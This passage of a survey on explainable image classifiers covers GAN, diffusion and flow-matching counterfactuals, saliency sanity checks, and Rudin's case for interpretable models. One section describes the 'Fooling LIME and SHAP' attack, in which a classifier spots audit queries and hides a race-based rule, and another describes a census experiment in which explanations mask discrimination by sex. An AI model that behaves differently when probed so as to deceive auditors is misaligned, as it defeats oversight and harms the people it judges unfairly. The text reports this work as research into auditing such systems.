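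Wäldchen and colleagues show why $\kappa$ is necessary with an artificial dataset of fish and fruit. One class has six images with a different single fish in each, and one image with six fruits. The other class has six images with a different one of those fruits in each, and one image with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so the precision of selecting one is 0.5. Yet Merlin and Arthur can use "any fish" for the first class and "any fruit" for the second, and this fails on only one image in seven. With $\kappa = 1$, the formula would give a lower bound of 0.71 on precision, which is above the true value of 0.5. The correct $\kappa$ here is 6, which lowers the bound to 0.36.

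The proof covers two classes and assumes that every image belongs to exactly one of them. A larger problem in practice is that nobody can currently confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of selectable parts in an image, but if any set of pixels counts as a part, that number is enormous. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would have difficulty finding the harmful combinations even where they exist. They also assume that Morgana is about as capable as Merlin, since a weak adversary would make a bad explanation look safe.

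In tests on pairs of handwritten digits (2 against 4 and 6 against 9), which assumed that neither $\kappa$ nor $1/\alpha$ is large, the bound was always below the measured precision, as a lower bound should be. It was close for large selections but much too low for very small ones.

In another experiment, they trained the system on census data to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one feature per person, and penalised it for revealing "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin selected "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so Arthur could discriminate while the explanations looked harmless. When they required that Morgana fail at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to revealing "sex". A heavier penalty made it hide "sex" again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate reliably.

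The data excluded "marital status" and "relationship" because both are strongly correlated with sex. Had they been included, Merlin could have used them in place of sex, and Morgana could not have prevented it because the correlation is real. The guarantee also covers only what the selected part reveals about the class, not how Arthur uses it.

None of the GAN-based classifiers in the previous sections has an adversary of this kind. For Attri-Net, the adversary could be a second generator that takes X-rays of healthy people and is trained to produce maps that the final classifier classifies as diseased. It would be useful to test whether the classifier resists such maps, but the bound would not carry over directly, because it applies to parts of the original image and Attri-Net's maps are new images.

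## Using GANs to explain a classifier after training

A GAN can also explain a classifier that was trained earlier without a GAN. The generator's loss includes the classifier's output on the generated images, but the classifier's weights stay fixed. The explanation is therefore post-hoc, although the tools are the same as in Attri-Net or the model of Garg and colleagues.

### Turning a prediction up and down

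*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that lets the user supply an image and a desired change $\delta$ in the probability of a class. The generator then redraws the image so that the classifier's output changes by about that much. Changing $\delta$ in small steps produces a series of pictures in which, for example, a smile gradually appears.

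An encoder $E$ compresses the image $x$, and a conditional generator draws the new version:

$$x_\delta = G\big(E(x),\,c_f(x,\delta)\big)$$

The condition $c_f(x,\delta)$ is the number of the bin that contains the requested probability, $f(x)+\delta$. With ten bins, raising an image's probability from 0.15 to 0.85 means changing the condition from 2 to 9.

Training combines losses for three requirements. The adversarial loss makes the generated images realistic. A second loss penalises any gap between $f(x_\delta)$ and $f(x)+\delta$. Finally, a shift of $\delta$ followed by a shift of $-\delta$ should restore the original image, and $\delta = 0$ should leave it unchanged. This discourages the generator from replacing the person in the photograph, because it could not then recover the original face.

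Singla and colleagues tested their method on a classifier for cardiomegaly. They took chest X-rays to which the classifier gave a probability below 0.1, altered them to raise it above 0.9, and did the reverse for X-rays that started above 0.9. Heart size changed significantly in both directions, although the generator was given no information that heart size matters. They conclude that the generated hearts match real ones of the same class in size. The statistics are consistent with this for healthy hearts, but for enlarged hearts they report a p-value below 0.01, which points to a difference.

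Another test compared two smile classifiers. One was trained on photographs in which everyone who smiled was a man, and the other on balanced photographs. When the generator removed a smile, it also changed the person's apparent gender in 35% of the explanations for the biased classifier, compared with 8% for the other. When it added a smile, the figures were 12% and 7%. The method can thus reveal a bias, though much more clearly when removing a smile than when adding one.

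Singla and colleagues note that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias. If the generator for the biased classifier was trained on the same photographs as the classifier, those photographs included no smiling women, and the generator might turn women into men regardless of what the classifier uses. Pairing the biased classifier with a generator trained on balanced photographs would show whether the classifier or the generator causes the change.

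### Searching a StyleGAN for single attributes

Progressive exaggeration changes all the relevant attributes at once. If a face gets wrinkles and glasses together, the viewer cannot tell which made the classifier predict "old". *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which changes one attribute at a time. StylEx uses StyleGAN2's style coordinates, which are numbers that control the generator's layers. A single coordinate often controls a single visible property, such as how far a mouth is open.

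An encoder turns the image into a latent vector. The program appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to this vector, and the generator draws a copy $x'$ of the image. The encoder, generator and discriminator train together on

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + D_{\text{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual GAN loss, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a standard StyleGAN2 penalty that makes the latent space smoother. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the sum of the pixel differences between $x$ and $x'$, their LPIPS distance, and the difference between their latent vectors. The last term compares the classifier's outputs for the two images. If the classifier gives the original leaf a probability of 0.9 of being sick and the copy 0.5, this term is 0.51. It is zero when the outputs match.

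After training, a search called AttFind looks for the coordinates that affect the classifier's prediction. To explain what makes the classifier predict "dog", it takes images that the classifier labels as something else, moves each coordinate up and down, and records how the score for "dog" changes. It ignores coordinates that raise the average score when moved in either direction. It picks the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that effect exceeds a threshold, and repeats the search on the rest.

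Suppose there are three photographs of cats, the threshold is 1, and the "dog" score changes as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Attribute | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping ears | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Eye shape | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Open mouth | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

AttFind picks the ears first and sets aside cats 1 and 2. For cat 3, the mouth has the largest effect, so AttFind picks it next and stops because no images are left. Eye shape is left out, although it has a larger average effect than the mouth. Because the search looks for a short list of attributes that covers the images, it can miss an attribute the classifier uses.

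The user sees the original next to the altered image, often as an animation, with the classifier's probability in the corner of each. For a single photograph, the program can show the strongest attributes separately or combine them until the prediction flips.

Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the attributes by showing them two animations of one attribute and asking which of two further animations showed the same one. Participants were right 93.3% of the time for cats and dogs and 98.3% for the apparent age of faces. When an older method chose the coordinates from an ordinary StyleGAN2, they were right 65% and 85% of the time.

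Lang and colleagues also measured how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the prediction. The middle column shows the results of the same search on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Trained without the classifier (%) | StylEx (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Apparent age | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9 | 66.7 |
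| Sick and healthy leaves | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Retinal disease | 0.0 | 100 |

Training the generator with the classifier makes little difference for faces, because any good face generator can draw glasses and beards. It matters much more for retinas, where the signs of disease are small. The generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking eyes, so none of its coordinates could show what the classifier had detected. Telling cats from dogs is hard to explain because they differ in so many ways. Flipping 94% of the predictions took 40 coordinates, more than most people would want to look through.

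### Translating images from one class to the other

GANterfactual, by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), starts from CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of image into another without matched training pairs. One generator, $G$, turns healthy chest X-rays into X-rays with pneumonia, and a second, $F$, does the reverse. Each generator has a discriminator that compares its output with real images of the target class. The cycle loss penalizes differences between $F(G(x))$ and $x$, and an identity loss penalizes each generator for changing an image that already belongs to its target class.

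An ordinary CycleGAN takes no account of the classifier. It translates between the labels in the dataset, and the classifier may get some labels wrong or ignore some features that distinguish the classes. Mertes and colleagues therefore added a loss based on the classifier's two output probabilities, $C_2$:

$$L_{\text{counter}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert C_2(G(x)) - (0,1)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\lVert C_2(F(y)) - (1,0)\rVert^2$$

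Here $x$ is a healthy X-ray, $y$ is one with pneumonia, and the second probability is for pneumonia. If the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to a translated healthy X-ray, it already labels the image as pneumonia, but the loss is still 0.18. Mertes and colleagues wanted obvious changes that non-experts could understand, so they set the target probabilities to 0 and 1. Targets such as 0.49 and 0.51 would give counterfactuals closer to the decision boundary.

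The classifier was AlexNet, an early image network, with an accuracy of 91.7%. GANterfactual flipped its prediction for 94.68% of the test images, whereas an ordinary CycleGAN flipped only 37.75%. In the user study, participants used a slider to blend the original X-ray into the counterfactual.

Given the ordinary CycleGAN's low flip rate, its translations must have lacked something that the classifier relies on. If they had resembled real images of the other class in every respect, the classifier should have recognised about nine in ten of them. The extra loss raised the flip rate, but the generator could have achieved this by drawing the missing signs of disease or by finding a pattern that fools the classifier. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that the flip rate does not measure how good the explanations are.

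### Images from a hidden layer

InterpretGAN, from Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, shows what happens inside the classifier. It trains a separate generator for each layer. The generator takes the layer's output $l$, compressed by a small network, and draws an image from it. The objective is

$$\min_G \max_D\; V(D,G) - \lambda\, I\big(G(l);\,f(x)\big)$$

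where $V$ is the usual GAN objective and $I$ is the mutual information between the generated image and the classifier's prediction for the original. Computing $I$ directly is too hard, so the program uses a lower bound, which is high when the classifier gives the generated image the same label as the original. There is no reconstruction loss, so the generated image may differ from the original.

The user sees a row of images, one per layer. In one example from a gender classifier, a woman's hat gradually turns into hair. In another, a microphone disappears and the generator fills in the part of the face behind it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the classifier drops irrelevant features layer by layer.

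The layer's output may still contain information about the hat, however. The loss rewards the generator for drawing a realistic face that gets the right label, with or without a hat. One could test this by training a decoder to rebuild the photograph from the same layer and checking whether the hat appears.

The method gives clearer results for adversarial examples, which are images with small perturbations designed to cause a wrong prediction. Zheng and colleagues perturbed handwritten digits, generated an image from each layer and classified it. For an ordinary network, the classifier recognised the true digit in 52.6% of the images from the first layer and 3.5% of those from the last. For a network trained to resist such attacks, the figures were 95.1% and 89.5%. The perturbation therefore takes effect gradually, and in the generated images a "0" turns into a "6" over several layers.

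### One X-ray, two explanations

Suppose a hospital's ordinary classifier gives a patient's chest X-ray a 0.94 probability of cardiomegaly. A post-hoc generator redraws the X-ray with a smaller heart and without the patient's pacemaker, and the probability falls to 0.06. These numbers are again invented.

The doctor can conclude that the two changes together, along with any she cannot see, flip the prediction, but not that the size of the heart was the reason. If the generator learned from X-rays in which pacemakers are more common among patients with enlarged hearts, it would tend to remove the pacemaker whether or not the classifier uses it. The hospital can test the effect of each change by making it separately. If shrinking the heart lowers the probability only to 0.90 but removing the pacemaker lowers it to 0.10, the classifier was mainly recognising pacemakers.

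Attri-Net might give the same X-ray a probability of 0.94 from a map that darkens the edges of the heart, as in the earlier example, where the left edge contributed 1.80 to a total of 2.80. Setting that part of the map to zero would reduce the total to 1.00 and the probability to 0.73. The doctor can be certain of this because the classifier computes the probability from that total.

But the pacemaker could have influenced Attri-Net's generator in the same way as the trace of the portable scanner, so she cannot conclude that the heart's edges in the X-ray caused the prediction. She also cannot assume that Attri-Net would classify its own counterfactual as healthy, because none of its losses requires this. To check either, she would have to edit the X-ray and run the model again, as she would for the post-hoc explanation.

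Unlike the map, the counterfactual tests the whole classifier, but only on one combined change. The post-hoc method also explains the classifier the hospital already uses, whereas Attri-Net would have to replace it.

### Realistic changes and relevant changes

The pacemaker example shows that a realistic change can be irrelevant to the classifier. The opposite error happens when the classifier uses a feature that the generator cannot produce or is not trained to produce, as in the retina example.

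A change in the classifier's decision can also have a misleading cause. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) define a counterfactual as an image that is close to the original, that the classifier assigns to the target class, and that is likely under the distribution of real images. An adversarial example meets the first two conditions but is unlikely under that distribution. They propose measuring how unlikely the new image is by how many more bits a generative model needs to encode it than the original. An adversarial example should need many more.

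These conditions apply to the image as a whole, and a generated image can contain both kinds of change. Suppose the generator clears up the cloudy areas in a lung and also adds a faint pattern to every pixel. The viewer sees only the clearer lung, but the pattern may have flipped the prediction. CycleGAN's cycle loss encourages the generator to add such a pattern, because the reverse generator has to restore the original cloudiness exactly and needs information about where it was.

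One way the methods try to keep the generated change relevant is to use a loss that trains the generator to produce images consistent with the classifier's output, such as the last term in StylEx. This encourages the generator to draw the features the classifier uses, and for retinal images, the top attributes StylEx found match known signs of disease. However, a faint pattern that fools the classifier would also lower this loss.

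The other approach is to limit the size of the change through cycle, identity or pixel losses. These discourage unnecessary edits but do little to prevent faint patterns. In an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 1/255, which nobody would notice, adds up to about 1,028. Brightening a patch of 100 by 100 pixels by 0.2 adds up to 2,000. A penalty on the sum of absolute changes is therefore lower for the invisible pattern than for the visible patch.

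A simple check would be to copy only the visible changes into the original image. If the prediction still flips, those changes are enough to explain it.

### Diffusion models and flow matching

Diffusion models have improved the images considerably. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents ECED, a method that restricts where the image may change. A saliency method marks the regions that matter for the original label. ECED then changes the latent code of those regions to raise the target class's score, while a diffusion model keeps the result realistic. It sets the gradient to zero everywhere else.

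The table compares ECED with STEEX, an older GAN-based method, and ACE, another diffusion method, on photographs of faces. The task was to change the prediction for smiling or age. The last two columns show the average number of facial attributes that changed, as measured by a separate network.

| Method | FID, smile | FID, age | Attributes changed, smile | Attributes changed, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
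| STEEX (GAN) | 21.9 | 26.8 | 5.27 | 5.63 |
| ACE (diffusion) | 3.21 | 5.31 | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| ECED (latent diffusion) | 7.56 | 12.4 | 1.32 | 0.84 |

Both diffusion methods produce more realistic images than the GAN and change fewer attributes. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since ECED explained a different classifier and Luu and colleagues took the other methods' results from the ACE paper. Methods that barely change the image also tend to get better FID scores, because FID compares the counterfactuals with the original photographs.

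The average number of changed attributes per image is low enough to raise doubt. An average of 0.84 means that the separate network detected no changed attribute in at least 16% of the images. If age is among the attributes it checks, the classifier's prediction for age flipped in those images without a change in age that the separate network could detect, as one would expect from an adversarial perturbation.

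ECED is also limited to changing the regions marked by the saliency map. If the map misses a part of the background that the classifier uses, the explanation will show some other change that also flips the prediction. In a test on 100 images, making the regions smaller reduced the flip rate from 100% to 95%. ECED is also slow. It takes about 150 seconds per image and ACE takes 184 seconds, whereas GANterfactual needs only one pass through its generator.

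Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, use flow matching, which trains a network to move points gradually from one distribution to another. Here $z_1$ is the latent code of an image that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $z_0$ is random noise. The network $v$ learns the direction from one to the other at a point $z$ on the line between them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(t,z,c) - (z_1 - z_0)\rVert^2, \qquad z \approx (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

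To make a counterfactual, the program moves the image's code towards the noise using the current class, which removes information about that class. It then moves the code back using the target class. Small steps mix the two classes gradually, and the program can stop as soon as the prediction flips. The method needs only labels from the classifier, so it works even when there are no gradients, such as when people do the labelling.

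On handwritten digits, 98.7% of LeapFactual's counterfactuals got the target label. An earlier type of method, which trains the generator on the classifier's output as StylEx does, reached 94.2%, and a gradient search of the latent space reached 82.8%. LeapFactual also changed the digits less. For example, stroke area differed from the original by 17%, compared with 26% and 25% for the other two methods. The experiment did not compare LeapFactual directly with StylEx or GANterfactual, and LeapFactual used a variational autoencoder to generate the digits.

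For large photographs of faces, LeapFactual uses a pretrained StyleGAN3. Cao and colleagues left the GAN unchanged and trained only the flow network on its latent codes. Increasing the number of steps from five to 20 raised the share of 1,024 faces that got the target label for smiling from 70.6% to 99.3%, and raised the LPIPS distance from the original from 0.149 to 0.180. They report that training the flow network takes much more computation when the latent code is large, as in diffusion models, so a GAN's compact code is still an advantage.

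LeapFactual can also continue past the point where the prediction flips, so that the image looks more typical of the target class. Cao and colleagues call these counterfactuals "reliable". When they added these images to the training data of a weak galaxy classifier, its accuracy rose from 81.1% to 82.4%, whereas counterfactuals that stopped at the flip lowered it to 79.7%. But the changes made after the flip reflect what real galaxies of that type look like, and the classifier's prediction had already flipped without them. Counterfactuals that stop at the flip therefore show more about what this classifier responds to.

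## The argument for building explanations in

A hospital that can already explain its classifier with a post-hoc generator needs a reason to replace the classifier with a model like Attri-Net. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin writes mainly about bail, parole, credit and medicine, and argues that in such cases people should use models they can read instead of adding explanations to black boxes. Sarkar and colleagues cite her when they introduce their concept learner, and Garg and colleagues repeat part of the argument.

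The argument rests on four claims. First, a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. Second, when an explanation looks wrong, the user can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Third, an interpretable model need not be less accurate. Fourth, designers can build such models for the tasks people care about.

### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, readable model that imitates the black box. She argues that if the imitation matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. Any explanation of a black box that people need must therefore be wrong on some inputs. If the imitation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither model.

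The first step is sound, but the conclusion is too strong, because a program can run both models on an input and check whether they disagree. Rudin also describes a worse problem, in which the imitation gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a model predicts new arrests from age and criminal record, and both are correlated with race in the data. An imitation based on race could match most of the predictions. Its explanations would then give defendants' race as the reason, although the original model never used race.

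This argument can also apply to ante-hoc models. The concept classifier of Sarkar and colleagues imitates another classifier, and on ImageNet the two agree about 90% of the time, as in Rudin's example. Many post-hoc explanations are not imitations. A gradient map, for example, comes from the trained network itself and makes no predictions that could disagree with it. But some maps that seem to come from the network hardly depend on it.

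### Saliency maps from a scrambled network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones to erase what it had learned. They started at the output layer and worked back towards the input, making a new map after each step. A map that explains the network should change completely. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

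Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. The maps from these two guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a network or labels.

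Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, integrated gradients, sums gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. When the network's weights were randomized, a bird's outline was still visible in both kinds of map, but the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The multiplication helps explain why the outline survived. In an image of a digit, for example, the black background has the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape is visible even if the network has learned nothing.

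These results count against particular methods, and two common ones passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed, though on a simple network and synthetic images. However, passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

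The same test works for built-in explanations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps, and the maps changed substantially. The model of Garg and colleagues would fail at the first step, because randomizing the weights in the output layer would change the labels but leave the concept branch's explanations unchanged.

### Hiding a biased classifier

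LIME fits a weighted sum that approximates the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input. SHAP also relies on altered inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this reliance.

Their classifier combines two rules. The biased rule $f$ decides by race alone, or by gender in one dataset. The harmless rule $\psi$ uses something else, such as a made-up feature with no correlation to race. A detector, trained on real and altered inputs, chooses between the rules:

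$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks altered}\end{cases}$$

The classifier thus applies the biased rule to real people and the harmless rule to most of the queries from LIME and SHAP. Slack and colleagues tested the attack on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 credit applicants in Germany. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the attack moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation, and the percentage in which the disguised classifier still gave the biased rule's answer. All figures are for a harmless rule with one feature.

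| Data | LIME fooled | Same answer as biased rule | SHAP fooled | Same answer as biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| Communities | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Credit applicants | 91 | 100 | 85 | 80 |

The attack on LIME worked almost perfectly. The result for SHAP is less clear, because on the communities data the disguised classifier's output differed from the biased rule's in a quarter of cases. This happens only when the detector misclassifies a real case as an altered one, so that the classifier uses the harmless rule. If the two rules agree by chance half the time, the classifier must have used the harmless rule in about half of all cases. For those cases, an explanation that ranks the made-up feature first is correct.

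The attack shows that an auditor who has only LIME or SHAP cannot rule out deception. It does not show that LIME misdescribes ordinary classifiers, because it also requires a designer who intends to deceive. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. More realistic alterations might be another, since the attack fails if the detector cannot tell altered inputs from real ones. A GAN's generator learns to produce images that a discriminator struggles to tell from real ones, so altered images from a method like StylEx might be harder to exploit than photographs with pieces missing, but Slack and colleagues ran no tests on images.

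A dishonest designer can still make a built-in explanation misleading. In the census experiment by Wäldchen and colleagues, the explanations listed education and working hours while the classifier discriminated by sex.

### What a partial explanation can do

An explanation may be useful even if it does not match the model everywhere. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that people explain their own decisions, although the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. Similarly, a diagnosis program could help a doctor by showing her similar earlier cases, even if they told her nothing about how the program works. Lipton asks researchers to state what their explanations are for and to show that they serve that purpose.

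Many true statements about a classifier are much simpler than the classifier itself. In the earlier pacemaker example, removing the pacemaker from one X-ray sharply lowered the predicted probability of disease. That statement is exactly true of the hospital's classifier, and it is only about that patient.

Rudin also objects to counterfactuals. For a rejected loan applicant, the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest one to make in life. This hardly matters for an X-ray, since the patient isn't expected to change the image. Her other objection, which does apply to X-rays, is that a counterfactual gives one change sufficient to flip the prediction, when a quite different change might also have flipped it.

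Some post-hoc work searches inside the trained network for a circuit, a small set of the network's own units and connections that is enough to perform one task. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is a recent example, and it cites a study of how the language model GPT-2 computes "greater than". Because a circuit is part of the network, researchers can delete it and check whether the network loses the ability. A circuit covers only one task, but it describes the computation itself, so Rudin's objection to imitations does not apply.

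Guide Labs argues in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that many tools for studying a network's internals do not show what the network uses. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, can show that some information is present without showing that the network uses it. Guide Labs develops models with built-in explanations, so it has an interest in the question, but the criticism is fair. It applies equally to a concept branch whose output is not used to predict the label.

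### Is the model wrong, or the explanation?

Sarkar et al. and Garg et al. motivate their models with the second claim. If a post-hoc map for a photograph of a deer highlights the grass, either the classifier relies on grass or the map is wrong, and the user doesn't know which to repair. Rudin similarly complains that a black box with an explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot.

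Rudin's real-world example is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race even with age and criminal history included, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks the journalists' model may be wrong. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot check this by reading the formula while it remains secret.

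Whether a built-in explanation avoids the problem depends on the design. A side branch does not, because the label does not depend on the concepts. Sarkar and colleagues write in their introduction that separating explanation from prediction "is not ideal", but a little later say they "decouple" the two to preserve accuracy.

A model that predicts from its concepts does better because, if its explanation shows that "blue background" added most to the score for "ship", that concept did add most. The concept may still respond to something other than blue backgrounds, so the user has to decide whether the model or the concept's name is wrong. When people have labelled the concepts, the user can sometimes check by looking at the image. For example, if the score for bone spurs is high and the X-ray shows none, the concept network has made a mistake.

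With Attri-Net, a strange map is more informative than a sensible one. If the full weighted map shows a large contribution from the shoulder, the final classifier used the change that the generator made there, and the model has a fault. But a map that highlights the heart doesn't show that the model is sound, as the portable scanner example showed.

Rudin's example for images is a prototype network. During training, it selects parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it measures how similar parts of the picture are to these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The user sees the matching parts side by side, and the prediction is computed from those same similarities. But two heads can be similar in colour, outline or background, and the display doesn't show which similarity counted.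 Rudin criticises saliency maps for a more serious version of this fault, because they show which parts of an image the network used but not how it used them. In her example, one network's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical on the same photograph of a dog.

### Accuracy on tables and on images

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability always reduces accuracy. Most of her evidence comes from tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or the number of past crimes. One of her examples, a model with three rules, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs over 130 inputs.

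An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified by } f \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, each additional rule must reduce training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Short models also give users fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a $1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$ chance of containing at least one error.

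Matching COMPAS is weak evidence by itself because COMPAS, which experts designed from surveys, is not a machine-learning model, as Rudin notes. She also cites stronger evidence, from studies in which readable models predicted new arrests about as well as standard machine-learning methods and from a 2018 credit-scoring contest in which they did as well as black boxes. In her work on power grid failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

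Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate readable models. For a class of models $F$, let $L(f)$ be the error of model $f$ and $L^*$ the lowest error that a good algorithm reaches. The Rashomon set contains every model that does almost as well:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. The argument is plausible for tabular data, where very different algorithms often score about the same. It is weaker for images, where the choice of algorithm matters much more, as Rudin says. The argument also doesn't show how to find the readable model.

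A short list of rules about single pixels cannot recognise a deer. Rudin's evidence for images is that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were made from. In their own comparisons, Attri-Net and VisCoIN also come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. But in all three, most of the computation happens in a deep network that nobody can interpret, and only the last step can be inspected. The evidence on images therefore supports a much weaker claim than the three rules do.

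The concept learners with side branches don't provide even this evidence. Garg and colleagues compare their model only with other interpretable ones. Suppose an older interpretable model is right 80% of the time and a new one 90%. If an ordinary network with the same backbone reaches 95%, building in the explanation lowers accuracy by five points, but if the ordinary network reaches 89%, no accuracy is lost. The two interpretable models have the same scores in both cases, so comparing them can't show how much accuracy is lost. Measuring the loss requires training the same backbone on the same data in the same way but without the explaining parts, with several runs of each model to show how much the results vary by chance.

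Sarkar and colleagues say their method's accuracy is competitive with that of standard classifiers, but their main results don't include any standard classifiers for comparison. They also argue that trust can justify giving up a little accuracy. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy because a fixed list of concepts can omit information the task needs.

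### Which kind of interpretability?

The three rules and Attri-Net's maps both count as interpretable, but they have little in common. Lipton doubts that "interpretable" names one property at all. He distinguishes post-hoc explanation from transparency, and then divides transparency into three kinds:

- Simulatability means that a person could work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time.
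- Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has a meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it finds a unique solution.

The rule list is both simulatable and decomposable. VisCoIN's last step for birds is decomposable but not simulatable, because it connects 256 concepts to 200 species through 51,200 weights, and a person can check any one weight but cannot take in all of them. The deep network before that step is neither simulatable nor decomposable. Training with a GAN makes algorithmic transparency even harder to achieve, because the training is not guaranteed to converge.

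Lipton applies the same doubt to linear models, since one with thousands of inputs may be harder to understand than a small neural network. Even a single weight can mislead. For example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. This is presumably because people at high risk get vaccinated more often.

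Rudin would accept much of this, since she also says interpretability has no all-purpose definition. But it limits what anyone can conclude from her accuracy evidence. The strong performance of simulatable models on criminal records is not evidence that an image classifier with meaningful concept scores will perform well. A picture of a concept also doesn't give a network any of the three kinds of transparency.

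### Replacing the models people use

Post-hoc methods have a clear practical advantage because they work on models that already exist. Some need only the model's outputs, so a regulator can use them on a system whose owner keeps the weights secret. Users can also ask new questions about a model after it has been trained. With a built-in explanation, the designer has to choose the number and type of concepts before training, and changing either means retraining the model.

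The GAN version also takes longer to train, by a rough estimate about 2.1 times as long as a concept bottleneck model. This figure is the product of estimates by Sarkar and colleagues and Garg and colleagues, which come from different experiments. VisCoIN avoids retraining the largest part of the model by adding a concept layer to a fixed backbone.

Rudin admits that readable models take effort to build. They require people who know the subject, and finding the best model is often a hard computational problem. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. She argues that for a serious decision, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model, and that better algorithms help. CORELS, for example, found the best rule list for the Florida data in less than a minute.

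She sees a bigger obstacle in business, because a company can sell predictions from a secret formula but not from three rules that anyone can copy. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For image classifiers, even that would be valuable, because it would produce the comparison missing from the concept-learner papers.

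### Concepts in large language models

Language models are a harder test because retraining one is so expensive. An early text classifier with a concept layer relied on GPT-4 to judge the concepts in every text, which limited its tests to 250 texts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) removed the need for these queries and extended the approach to large classification datasets and text generation. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) used a concept layer to let a user control a property of the whole protein while the model still writes the sequence one unit at a time.

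The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters built by Guide Labs. The company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, was first author on the paper reporting the tests on scrambled networks. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse-engineering trained models has produced plausible explanations but no reliable control. Steerling has over 100,000 concepts, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets a goal of millions.

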